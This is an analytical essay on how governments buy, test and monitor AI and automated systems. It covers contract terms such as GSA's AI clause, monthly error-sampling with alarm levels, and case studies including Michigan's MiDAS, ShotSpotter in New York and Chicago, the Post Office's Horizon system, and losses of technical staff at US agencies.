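Cities set a cost threshold below which employees can buy things at their own discretion with a government-issued purchasing card. Olivia, a procurement director (names are pseudonyms), said that thresholds "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. That works well for school buses, but the price of an AI tool is a poor guide to how many people its mistakes will affect.

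Suppose a city lets staff spend up to $10,000 without a solicitation. It would review a $50,000 order for office chairs more closely than chatbot subscriptions for 30 caseworkers, which would cost $9,000 a year at $25 a month each. If each caseworker used the chatbot to summarise 20 case files a week for 50 weeks, it would summarise 30,000 files. If it left out something important in 2% of them, 600 files would be affected.

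Many AI tools cost even less. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Other cities use free online services or accept donations from companies, as New Orleans did when Palantir gave it predictive policing software. Adrian, an IT director, recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might have used it to improve its models. His city does not require departments such as the police to consult IT before they buy technology, and his office often learns of small purchases only afterward. In these purchases the city accepts the vendor's terms of use as written, so it has only the rights to test the tool or hear about changes that the vendor chose to offer.

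Some cities have partly closed this gap. Mari's city centrally reviews anything involving a vendor, including gifts. Three of the seven cities set up a separate AI review that can cover free and cheap tools, and one of them built it into its existing online purchasing system. Hana, who works there, was fairly confident that the system would catch any AI bought through it. But employees can sign up for free accounts on websites without using the purchasing system, so this kind of review will still miss some tools.

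### Contracts copied from another government

A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated with the vendor. The city avoids running its own solicitation and may get a better price than it could have negotiated alone. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate the terms, so these purchases lacked the new AI clauses that some of the cities had written.

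The city also relies on the first buyer's judgment about whether the product works. If a large county tested a document reader on its own typed forms, a small city whose residents send in handwritten ones learns very little from that test. But a city that piggybacks on a contract with strong audit rights gets rights it might never have won by itself. A buyer should therefore read the testing terms before it looks at the price.

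### A chatbot that GSA had not requested

Federal agencies can also acquire AI as part of other software. When GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, the vendor included a generative AI chatbot for customer support. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an added capability, not in response to any defined requirement.

An unrequested chatbot can still be useful, and agencies get new features sooner this way than by soliciting each one separately. But GSA had set no accuracy level for the chatbot, so no result would have counted as a failure. GAO warns that agencies run a higher risk of unexpected costs and model drift when their contracts lack AI terms. GSA could still have set a requirement afterward, for instance by collecting 300 questions that maintenance staff had already asked and checking the chatbot's answers against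 the equipment manuals. After a few days' work, GSA would have known whether to leave the chatbot switched on.

### FEMA's hazard-planning tool

FEMA knew it wanted generative AI to help draft parts of local communities' plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Officials on this project, Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, concluded that they would miss key deadlines if they awarded a new contract, so they ordered from GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, the catalogue of approved vendors. The existing contract limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award to improve the planning features.

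FEMA could presumably still read the drafts and judge them for itself, but the vendor had no duty to measure the errors and fix them. If FEMA's reviewers had found that the tool regularly confused flood zones, for example, the vendor would not have had to fix the problem. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. GAO does not give the reason, so the missing contract terms may have had nothing to do with it.

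OMB has said that shared contracts suit simple needs that are easy to standardise and require little agency involvement. Drafting disaster plans for particular towns does not fit that description. FEMA chose the shared contract for its speed, but many other agencies will have to use shared contracts. OMB told agencies in July 2025 to consolidate their buying through GSA, and the rewritten federal purchasing rules generally require them to use certain government-wide contracts unless an exception applies.

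### OneGov's discounts

GSA launched its OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate prices and terms with technology companies once, for the whole government. In August 2025 it reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The programme has since expanded to include smaller firms. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that the Maryland company (US)AI will give agencies significant discounts on licences and pilots until September 30, 2028.

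A discounted pilot lets an agency test a product on its own cases for very little money and walk away if the results are poor. But the discount doesn't require anyone to run the test, and it removes a manager's usual reason to ask whether the product is worth the price. Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff pays $2 a month for each of them during the discount and $30 afterward. Its yearly bill rises from $240,000 to $3.6 million, by which time staff have built the product into their work. The agency needs to measure the benefit while it can still easily leave. To do that, it needs a record of how long the same work took without the tool, which it can't collect after everyone has switched.

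GSA's negotiators also can't test whether a model suits each agency's purpose. For example, only the benefits agency has the claims needed to test whether a model can read a medical report.

### The case for buying quickly

Senior VA leaders told GAO that an award under the ordinary purchasing rules can take two years, and that at this pace agencies "are no longer purchasing innovation". An agency that carefully tests a language model at the start of such a process may receive an obsolete product at the end, or one quite different from what it tested. A GSA official argued against long commitments for a related reason, comparing today's AI vendors to the search engines of the early 2000s, when an agency could have committed to AltaVista shortly before Google overtook it.

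Slow purchasing also hurts people. If a tool would speed up disability claims, veterans wait longer for decisions with each month the department spends on paperwork. Cities also have reason to keep cheap purchases simple, because a procurement office that had to review every $20 subscription would have less time to review the police department's face recognition contract.

These are good arguments for shortening the process, but testing doesn't cause the delay. The VA leaders blamed market research and contract approval, which can itself take a year, while running a few hundred past cases through an existing product takes days or weeks. Agencies can buy quickly and still test seriously if the contract already gives them the right to test, so the terms of shared contracts matter more as agencies use them more. The Defense Department's other transaction agreements are also quick and can divide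 a purchase into stages, but they lack some of the default protections of an ordinary contract, and officials must decide which to add back.

### The terms that make testing possible

A buyer needs rights over its data and the system's outputs. FEMA, for example, has a separate tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Officials told GAO that they could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or the states because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. Sharing them would have helped with disaster recovery and probably also helped FEMA find errors, since state officials who had inspected the damaged houses could have compared their findings with the model's assessments. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme, held a two-day meeting on data rights for lawyers, programme staff and contracting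 officers, but its officials still wanted more training afterward.

Testing access has to cover the product that staff use, not only the underlying model. The buyer should be able to submit thousands of test cases automatically, and needs a promise that the vendor will not train on them.

Notice of a model change is useful only if the buyer can test the new version before losing the old one. Zava (2026) makes this distinction between notice and an evaluation window in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post that recommends GSA's terms to private buyers. While both versions are running, the buyer can compare them on the same past cases, say 5,000. If they disagree on 4%, staff have to judge only those 200, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If the old version is gone and the agency kept none of its outputs, staff may have to judge all 5,000, which would take about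 eight people a month.

Finally, the buyer needs to be able to leave the contract with a copy of its data in a format that other products can read. An agency that keeps its past questions, the system's answers and its staff's corrections can use them to test the next vendor's system. Without them, it has to start again. A buyer that can't afford to switch vendors will find it hard to act on a bad test result.

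### GSA's clause, from draft to final version

GSA has tried to write a single set of such terms for everyone who buys through it. It issued a first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026 and a revision on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It announced the final version in late September and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its own regulation, which let it postpone formal rulemaking.

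The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government run automated assessments at any time, using its own benchmarks on the system as configured for government users, and required the vendor to supply the tools. The test data and methods counted as government data, so vendors could not train their models on them, and the government did not have to disclose them. These terms come close to a contractual guarantee of held-out test data. Vendors also had to provide, on request, existing documents on known biases, limitations and performance.

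Under the draft, vendors had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use a new model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. Zava reports that the final clause still combines notice of changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The draft let an agency and a vendor agree to revise the terms on model changes in an individual order, so a hurried agency could have given up the 30-day overlap. It did not list the testing terms among those they could revise, so the agency would have kept its right to test.

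| Subject | March 2026 draft | Version mandatory from October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system | Large language models, and products in which one is a material feature |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor has dealt with the problem | At any time |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, if it broke the "unbiased AI" principles | At most 25% of the order, after termination for cause |
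| Other companies in the supply chain | Vendor answers for their compliance | Vendor uses "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors |

The change in the first row weakens evaluation the most. The June revision narrowed the clause from AI in general to large language models, and GAO describes only four of its 13 cases as generative AI. Airport face-matching software and conventional models that score claims for fraud would normally fall outside the final clause, although they can do more harm to an individual than most chatbots. Agencies that buy such systems have to write their own testing terms.

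For language models, the clause fixes much of what went wrong with FEMA's planning tool. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, says that GSA planned to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule in November 2026. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's policies, including those that users accept by clicking. An agency that orders generative AI from the schedule in a hurry would then have the right to assess it and to stop using it without negotiating for either, but it would still have no promise that the vendor will improve the tool.

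The government's right to information is weaker than its right to test. The June revision included an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In the March draft, the seven-day deadline for reporting a harmful change ran from the day the vendor identified the change, which could be well after it took effect. Even if the vendor noticed immediately, an agency that handles 2,000 claims each working day could decide 10,000 of them with the worse model before being told.

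### Objections from vendors, lawyers and civil society

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June revision. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the revision's narrower licence for the government and its protection of vendors' intellectual property. The first draft had banned foreign AI outright, and PSC also welcomed the move towards judging foreign ownership by risk. It wanted a phased introduction and less paperwork. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole clause and argued that the agency had no authority to issue it.

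Most contractors do not build the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that such companies cannot see a model's training data or internal workings, make its developer reveal them, or guarantee that the model is neutral. The coalition represents firms that sell to the government and has an interest in lighter requirements, but its objection is sound for requirements to provide documents. The objection is much weaker for performance requirements, as it was for the FactSheets, and a reseller whose model does badly in a test can offer a different one.

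The coalition also objected to the June wording that a model "must be truthful", because every current language model makes factual mistakes. It proposed "commercially reasonable efforts", and GSA settled on "reasonable efforts". An absolute duty was impossible to meet, but GSA could have replaced it with an accuracy threshold set in each order.

Will reports that Nvidia warned in its comments that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never receive government data, which would shut those models out of government contracts. GSA accepted much of this. The final clause requires vendors to pass its duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) also reports that the final language includes changes industry groups had requested.

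Civil society groups worried more about how the government would use its powers. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" from an executive order. GSA removed the list of principles, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the requirement had been unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement but thought an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its politics.

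The government may still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she could not pin down. This is a problem for testing as well as for free speech, because if the order does not define the term, an official can read a model's answers before deciding what counts as a failure. Agencies could avoid this by writing the questions and the pass mark before the test, as they should for accuracy.

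### When a small buyer can insist

GSA could impose a clause on every company that wants to sell language models through its contracts, but cities have to persuade each vendor. Many cities borrow from the Vendor Agreement of the GovAI Coalition, the group of public bodies behind the AI FactSheet. This ready-made addendum requires a vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. The agreement also covers AI systems other than language models, so a city that got a vendor to sign it for a fraud detector would have rights that GSA's clause does not give a federal agency buying the same product.

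Vendors often refuse cities' requests. City employees told the researchers about companies that refused to give them data about the city's own staff or residents, let them opt out of new AI features, or stop using city data for training. In some cases the contract was already in force, which left the city little to bargain with. Several employees regretted terms they had negotiated before a problem appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

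Even large cities can struggle to switch off AI features in software they depend on. Six employees described this problem, and three of them worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. Another city was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker and stopped paying for Zoom. It presumably had other ways to hold video calls, whereas a city can't easily abandon the office software that all its departments use. A small buyer can therefore insist on testing terms if it hasn't yet signed, a rival product would do, and the person asking has the authority to cancel the purchase.

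A city can also make its request cheaper to grant by using the same terms as other cities. If a vendor needs 20 hours at $100 an hour to answer one city's questions and set up a test account, that costs $2,000, or a quarter of the revenue from an $8,000 contract. Many vendors would reasonably give up the sale. If 50 cities ask for the same answers and kind of access, the cost falls to $40 per city. This is the best argument for standard terms, and a reason for cities to change them only where necessary.

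One company voluntarily told a city about the conditions in which its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to avoid using them in those conditions. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of uncooperative vendors, and some employees thought the law should require companies to disclose basic facts, such as how they will use residents' data, before selling to anyone. Such a law would matter most for the office software that a city can't stop using.

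## Monitoring a system after it is in use

An acceptance test measures how well a system did on one set of cases on one date. If the contract includes audit rights and notice of new models, the buyer can keep checking the system after that, but someone has to do the checking for as long as the system runs.

### What can change after launch

A system's performance can fall even if nobody changes the model. FEMA's damage-assessment model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. Suppose a model like this judges damage correctly for 90% of ordinary houses but only 60% of mobile homes. In a county where 10% of homes are mobile homes, it will be right 87% of the time. If the next hurricane hits a county where 40% are mobile homes, it will be right 78% of the time.

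A vendor's update can also make a system perform worse, and that problem has a different remedy. If the system does worse on old test cases as well as recent ones, the model has probably changed, and the vendor should restore the old version. If it does worse only on recent cases, the agency may have to stop using it for some of them until the vendor has retrained it. The agency should record the model's version number with every output, since otherwise it can't tell when an unannounced update took effect.

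Staff may also start using a system for something nobody tested. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects possible gunfire and alerts police to its location. According to *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the system has changed how some officers see and treat people in areas with frequent alerts. In their reports on stops, officers sometimes cited the general volume of alerts in the area rather than a particular alert. Even if the system detected gunfire perfectly, the number of alerts in an area could be a bad guide to whom the police should stop there.

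Staff may come to rely on the system too much. An agency can estimate this by comparing how often the system is wrong with how often staff change its answers. If random checks show that 5% of answers are wrong but staff change only 1%, staff are catching at most one mistake in five.

### A monthly check with an alarm level

Suppose the benefits agency uses AI to read doctors' letters and record the diagnosis, and the AI normally gets 5% of letters wrong. Each month a clerk picks 200 letters at random from all the letters the AI has read, and reads them without seeing the AI's answers. At 15 minutes a letter, this takes 50 hours, about a third of one employee's month.

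The clerk would expect about 10 errors, but by luck alone might find six one month and 14 the next. The agency therefore needs an alarm level, a number of errors at which it will investigate. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding at least $k$ errors among $n$ letters is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For 200 letters, this gives:

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm each month (error rate still 5%) | Chance of catching a rise to 10% each month |
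|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | 7.8%, about once a year | 91% |
| 17 errors | 2.4%, about once in three and a half years | 79% |
| 20 errors | 0.3%, about once in 30 years | 53% |

With the alarm at 17, the agency would catch a doubling of the error rate in about four months out of five, and the chance of missing it two months in a row would be about 4%. If a mistake could make someone lose their benefits, I would set the alarm at 15 and accept one pointless investigation a year.

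Checking fewer letters would save work but make the alarm less reliable. If the agency checked 50 letters a month and set the alarm at six errors, it would have more false alarms than with 200 letters and an alarm at 17, and it would catch the same doubling of the error rate only 38% of the time.

Small rises in the error rate are also hard to detect. If it goes from 5% to 7%, the alarm at 17 will go off in only about one month in four. Adding up the results over several months helps. Over six months the clerk checks 1,200 letters and would normally find about 60 errors, so an alarm at 76 would catch the rise more than 80% of the time with few false alarms.

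The normal rate is an estimate. If an agency measured 5% on 1,000 letters in its acceptance test, the true rate could be 6.4%, and the alarm at 17 would then go off about one month in seven even if nothing had changed. The agency should recalculate the normal rate after the first few months if it was satisfied with the results in those months.

This method works less well for a fraud detector, because 200 random claims would contain only about two frauds. The agency should sample flagged and unflagged claims separately. Out of every 10,000 claims, the tool that catches 80% of fraud and flags 2% of honest claims leaves 9,722 unflagged, 20 of which are fraudulent. A clerk who checks 200 unflagged claims a month will therefore find about five missed frauds in a year. If the tool's detection rate fell by half, the clerk would find about 15, but the agency might take most of a year to notice the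 change.

Investigators can speed this up by adding recent confirmed frauds to the normal flow of claims and counting how many the tool flags. These will mostly be of a kind the agency already knows how to find, so random checks are still necessary.

### MiDAS, which accused people without human review

Many agencies wait for complaints instead of taking random samples. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency received many complaints about its fraud system but kept using it for nearly two years.

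The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It had hired FAST Enterprises to "design, configure and implement" FAST's commercial software, and CSG Government Solutions to help manage the project. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2022), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit brought by claimants, describes the contractors' employees as working alongside state staff and using state email addresses. According to testimony, the agency alone decided the rules that MiDAS applied. If so, the vendor was not hiding its method from the buyer.

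MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent the claimants a questionnaire. It found fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It could then start collecting the money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported.

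The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold under MiDAS. Either the old system had been missing four frauds in five or the new one was accusing innocent people. The agency took the first view, and it had a financial reason to. Michigan fined people four times the amount they had supposedly taken. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency's income from fraud cases and fines rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year, and that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings.

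The Michigan Auditor General, the state's public auditor, reported on the system in February 2016. Judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them on appeal, and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the other 92%, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so the 92% isn't an error rate for all findings. The state then reviewed the findings itself:

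| Who reviewed | Which fraud findings | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, reported by the Auditor General in 2016 | Those that claimants appealed | 92% |
| The state, first review, 2016 | 22,427 of 53,633 | 93% |
| The state, full review, 2017 | 40,195 made by computer alone | 85% |
| The state, full review, 2017 | 22,589 that an investigator also handled | 44% |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for the first review, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives those for the full review. The 85% is a better figure than the 93% that newspapers often quote, because it covers every finding that the computer made alone and that nobody appealed.

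"Wrong" here means that the state withdrew the finding of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the state says, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The distinction matters because the penalty for fraud is four times the sum. In other cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the claimant had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and was out of work for the other seven could look as if they had earned about $460 every week. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people on incomplete information (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*).

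The agency could have found this out in the first month without statisticians. If 85% of the automatic findings were wrong, an official who checked ten at random would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least five mistakes. The check would have taken perhaps a day or two.

Appeals were a much worse source of information. Claimants' appeals resolved 4,955 of the MiDAS cases, about 7% of the total. The other 62,784 went unappealed, yet the state later reversed about 70% of them. Some people don't appeal because they never see the notice, and others can't afford to fight it. A sudden rise in appeals is a good reason to investigate, but a low number of appeals is not evidence that a system works.

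The 44% figure should also concern agencies that rely on human review as a safeguard, because investigators let through thousands of findings that the state later withdrew. The two groups of cases probably differed, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't precisely measure what investigators contributed. Charette also cites an automated system at the Department of Veterans Affairs that significantly overestimated the disability benefits veterans should receive. Only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings were later overridden.

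The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and in January 2017 the governor signed a law that bans fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press (2017)). The state said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In October 2022 it announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the harm to claimants (State of Michigan (2022)), and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covers about 3,000 people (Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The group is small because Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. The federal claims against two of the agency's supervisors failed in 2023 because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown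 that the procedures in their own cases violated clearly established law (Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### ShotSpotter's 90% and 13%

The New York City Police Department did monitor its vendor, month after month, and even docked its fees. The trouble was the measure. When the department renewed its ShotSpotter contract in 2021, it added a target: the system should detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered and locate it to within 25 metres. The parties calculated performance like this:

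$$\text{performance} = \frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed shootings} + \text{shootings wrongly dismissed as noise}}$$

This formula counts alerts set off by fireworks, so each false alert raises the score. In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, so it scored 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts for firecrackers, it would have met the 90% target.

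The formula also gives the vendor an incentive to send doubtful alerts. Before an alert goes out, a vendor employee listens to the recording and decides whether it is gunfire. Under the contract, wrongly dismissing a real shooting counts against the vendor, while sending a doubtful alert does not. I don't know whether this influenced the employees' decisions, but a buyer shouldn't write a contract that creates this incentive.

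Measured this way, ShotSpotter met its target throughout 2022 in every borough except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of the 12 months. The police deducted credits from its invoices for two quarters. From January to June 2023, it scored above 90% in all five boroughs.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, compared the alerts with what officers found at the scene. In the eight months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers went to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings, judged 47 (5%) unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings.

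The 90% is meant to measure sensitivity (the share of shootings caught), and the 13% is close to precision (the share of alerts that are right), so even a good detector could score high on one and low on the other. But the contract's formula doesn't measure sensitivity. ShotSpotter sent 940 alerts in June 2023, and it could have missed 104 shootings that month and still scored 90%. If only confirmed shootings are counted, it would then have caught 122 of 226, or 54%.

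Chicago had found something similar. The city's inspector general counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 that led to a police response. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of the total, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Chicago had bought the system for $33 million over three years by copying a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had awarded. It extended its contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general published these figures.

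The company, which changed its name to SoundThinking in 2023, says the New York audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), a reply from June 2024, cites a 50% rise in the city's shootings in one week compared with 2023. Clark is the company's chief executive, and Bratton is a former New York police commissioner. The rise is a reason to want a gunshot detector, but it doesn't show that ShotSpotter works.

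The police argued more convincingly that the auditors counted only what officers confirmed during the first visit, and that later investigation might confirm more. Some shootings also leave no casing, victim or witness. The share of June 2023 alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unresolved alerts was a real shooting, to 95%, if all of them were. The audit therefore shows that the police don't know how accurate the system is, but not that it is inaccurate. The Comptroller's office later confused the share of alerts confirmed with the share of shootings detected when it wrote in a report that ShotSpotter "only identified actual shootings 13% of the time".

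To narrow the range, the police could fire test rounds at unannounced times and places and count how many the system catches. Independent listeners could also review a random sample of, say, 200 unresolved recordings mixed with recordings of known gunfire and known fireworks, without knowing which was which. Their accuracy on the known recordings would show how far to trust their judgments of the unresolved ones.

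The audit also contains some evidence in ShotSpotter's favour. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors, although published figures had implied a difference of about five minutes. But officers spent at least 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm, assuming only one officer went each time. That is about 13 hours for each confirmed shooting that nobody had reported to 911. Some cities would think that worthwhile, but New York had never calculated it because the police did not track the time.

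New York's Comptroller advised the police department not to renew its ShotSpotter contract in December 2024 without a proper evaluation. The police replied that losing the system might endanger the public and that an evaluation before the renewal was "not feasible", though nearly six months remained. The city renewed the contract for three years. In Chicago, Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised in his campaign to end the contract, let it lapse, and the police stopped using the system in September 2024. Before deciding, neither city seems to have run a test that could establish how often the alerts were right.

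### Horizon and the vendor's error log

A vendor that runs a system may learn about faults long before its customer does. From 1999, Britain's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system run by a company that became part of Fujitsu, to work out how much money each branch should hold. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Fujitsu kept the log of known errors, and the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to tell it about them.

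About 1,000 people were convicted based on Horizon's figures. In the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, the retired judge Wyn Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of the system could make errors, yet the Post Office kept insisting that its data were reliable. So the buyer's dependence on its vendor only partly explains what happened.

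A buyer of AI as a service will often be in the same position as the Post Office. Its contract should entitle it to see the vendor's error log, including faults that other customers reported. The buyer should also count complaints by type across all its offices. If 50 branch managers each report an unexplained shortfall, an official who sees all the reports should suspect the software, though one who handles a single report may suspect the manager.

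### FEMA's renewal

FEMA's staff did better than Michigan's agency or the Post Office because they found the weaknesses in the damage-assessment model themselves. But FEMA kept the vendor without documenting those weaknesses, and GAO points out that other FEMA staff using the same contract after disasters elsewhere might never learn how reliable the model was.

Colleagues in other states would have needed the warning most, because the staff expected the model to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO doesn't say whether the officials who decided to continue knew about the problems informally, or why FEMA has since retired the model.

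A useful record would have been short. It could have listed the types of dwelling the model confused, how often it confused them in a sample of inspected houses, the regions where nobody had tested it, and what the vendor promised to fix. Whoever handled the renewal could then have made the fix a condition, or limited the model to regions where it had passed a test. A buyer has more leverage just before a renewal than at any other time after signing, so it should have the results of its monthly checks ready several months before the contract ends.

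## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A clerk can read 200 doctors' letters a month and count the mistakes, but technical staff have to choose the sample, decide how many mistakes should trigger an alarm, and challenge the vendor when that happens. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed for its study of AI purchases said they had limited access to such staff, mainly data scientists and software engineers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which buys machine learning to spot unusual activity on government networks, relies on these experts to oversee the vendor after the award. Its officials said that trouble getting them had delayed work on the purchase. GAO does not report how long the delays were or whether the agency ended up with a worse tool.

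The Defense Department's Responsible AI Division was set up to build trust in military AI through testing, evaluation and monitoring. By February 2026 the department had filled three of the division's ten authorised posts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reported on a GAO audit published that October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the same audit, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation.

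The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three people. That ratio overstates their workload, because the division mostly writes guidance and the military services do much of the checking themselves. But the services also wanted help, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems between late 2024 and August 2025, when the council that coordinates this work was not meeting.

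The Pentagon may have experts it doesn't know about. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*. A programme office that needs a statistician for two weeks to design an acceptance test could therefore miss one already on staff. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

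### What the IRS lost in five months

Most of this evidence comes from officials who say they are short of staff, as officials usually do. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is a better test because it had an AI staff at the start of 2025 and lost much of it by May. GAO examined the effects in a 2026 audit.

The IRS research and statistics unit lost 63 people who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff. The team that keeps track of the agency's AI lost more than three quarters of its people, including contractors. Another team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its staff and then paused or suspended its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The purchasing office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June, when about 80% of the agency's uses of AI involved some contracting.

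The effects on evaluation were fairly direct. The team that tracked AI stopped reviewing the quality of entries in the agency's AI inventory. Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, which was looking for contracts to cut, repeatedly asked officials to justify individual contracts. The officials struggled to answer because the colleagues who knew the technical details had left. The IRS also cancelled the contract for one of its two AI translation tools without consulting the people responsible for it. Officials who used that tool told GAO it had advantages over the other one, including a glossary of tax terms that they could improve.

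The cuts did not cause all of the agency's problems. GAO first reported in June 2025 that officials didn't know ID.me, the company they paid to verify taxpayers' identities, was using AI to do so. The agency still had thousands of contract documents that nobody had checked for AI.

Replacing these people will be slow. Some came back, but the IRS moved many of them to other work. The agency has an indefinite hiring freeze, and the federal government may hire only one person for every four who leave. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needs, and its workforce planners said they were waiting for strategic plans from above. It agreed to GAO's recommendation to make a plan but had none in place by March 2026 (Government Executive, *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*).

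The same thing happened across the government, which pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff in 2025. In a survey of 189 agency data leaders by the non-profit Data Foundation, about 40% said they had lost six or more employees that year. Nextgov/FCW's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) also reports that nearly 60% of chief data officers now have five or fewer staff.

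### Britain's shortage

The UK has not had cuts on this scale, but it is short of the same people. In a survey by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, 70% of public bodies said difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to using AI. About half of the jobs advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. Both figures are from *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

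Buyers who understand technology are scarcer still. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) counted about 6,000 people in the government's commercial network, 15 of whom managed relationships with the 19 largest digital suppliers. Another 28,000 civil servants worked on digital and data. Departments run their own contracts, so the 15 were not supervising all £14 billion of yearly spending alone. But the auditors had seen no formal assessment of what digital purchasing skills the government needs, and no plan to recruit people who have them.

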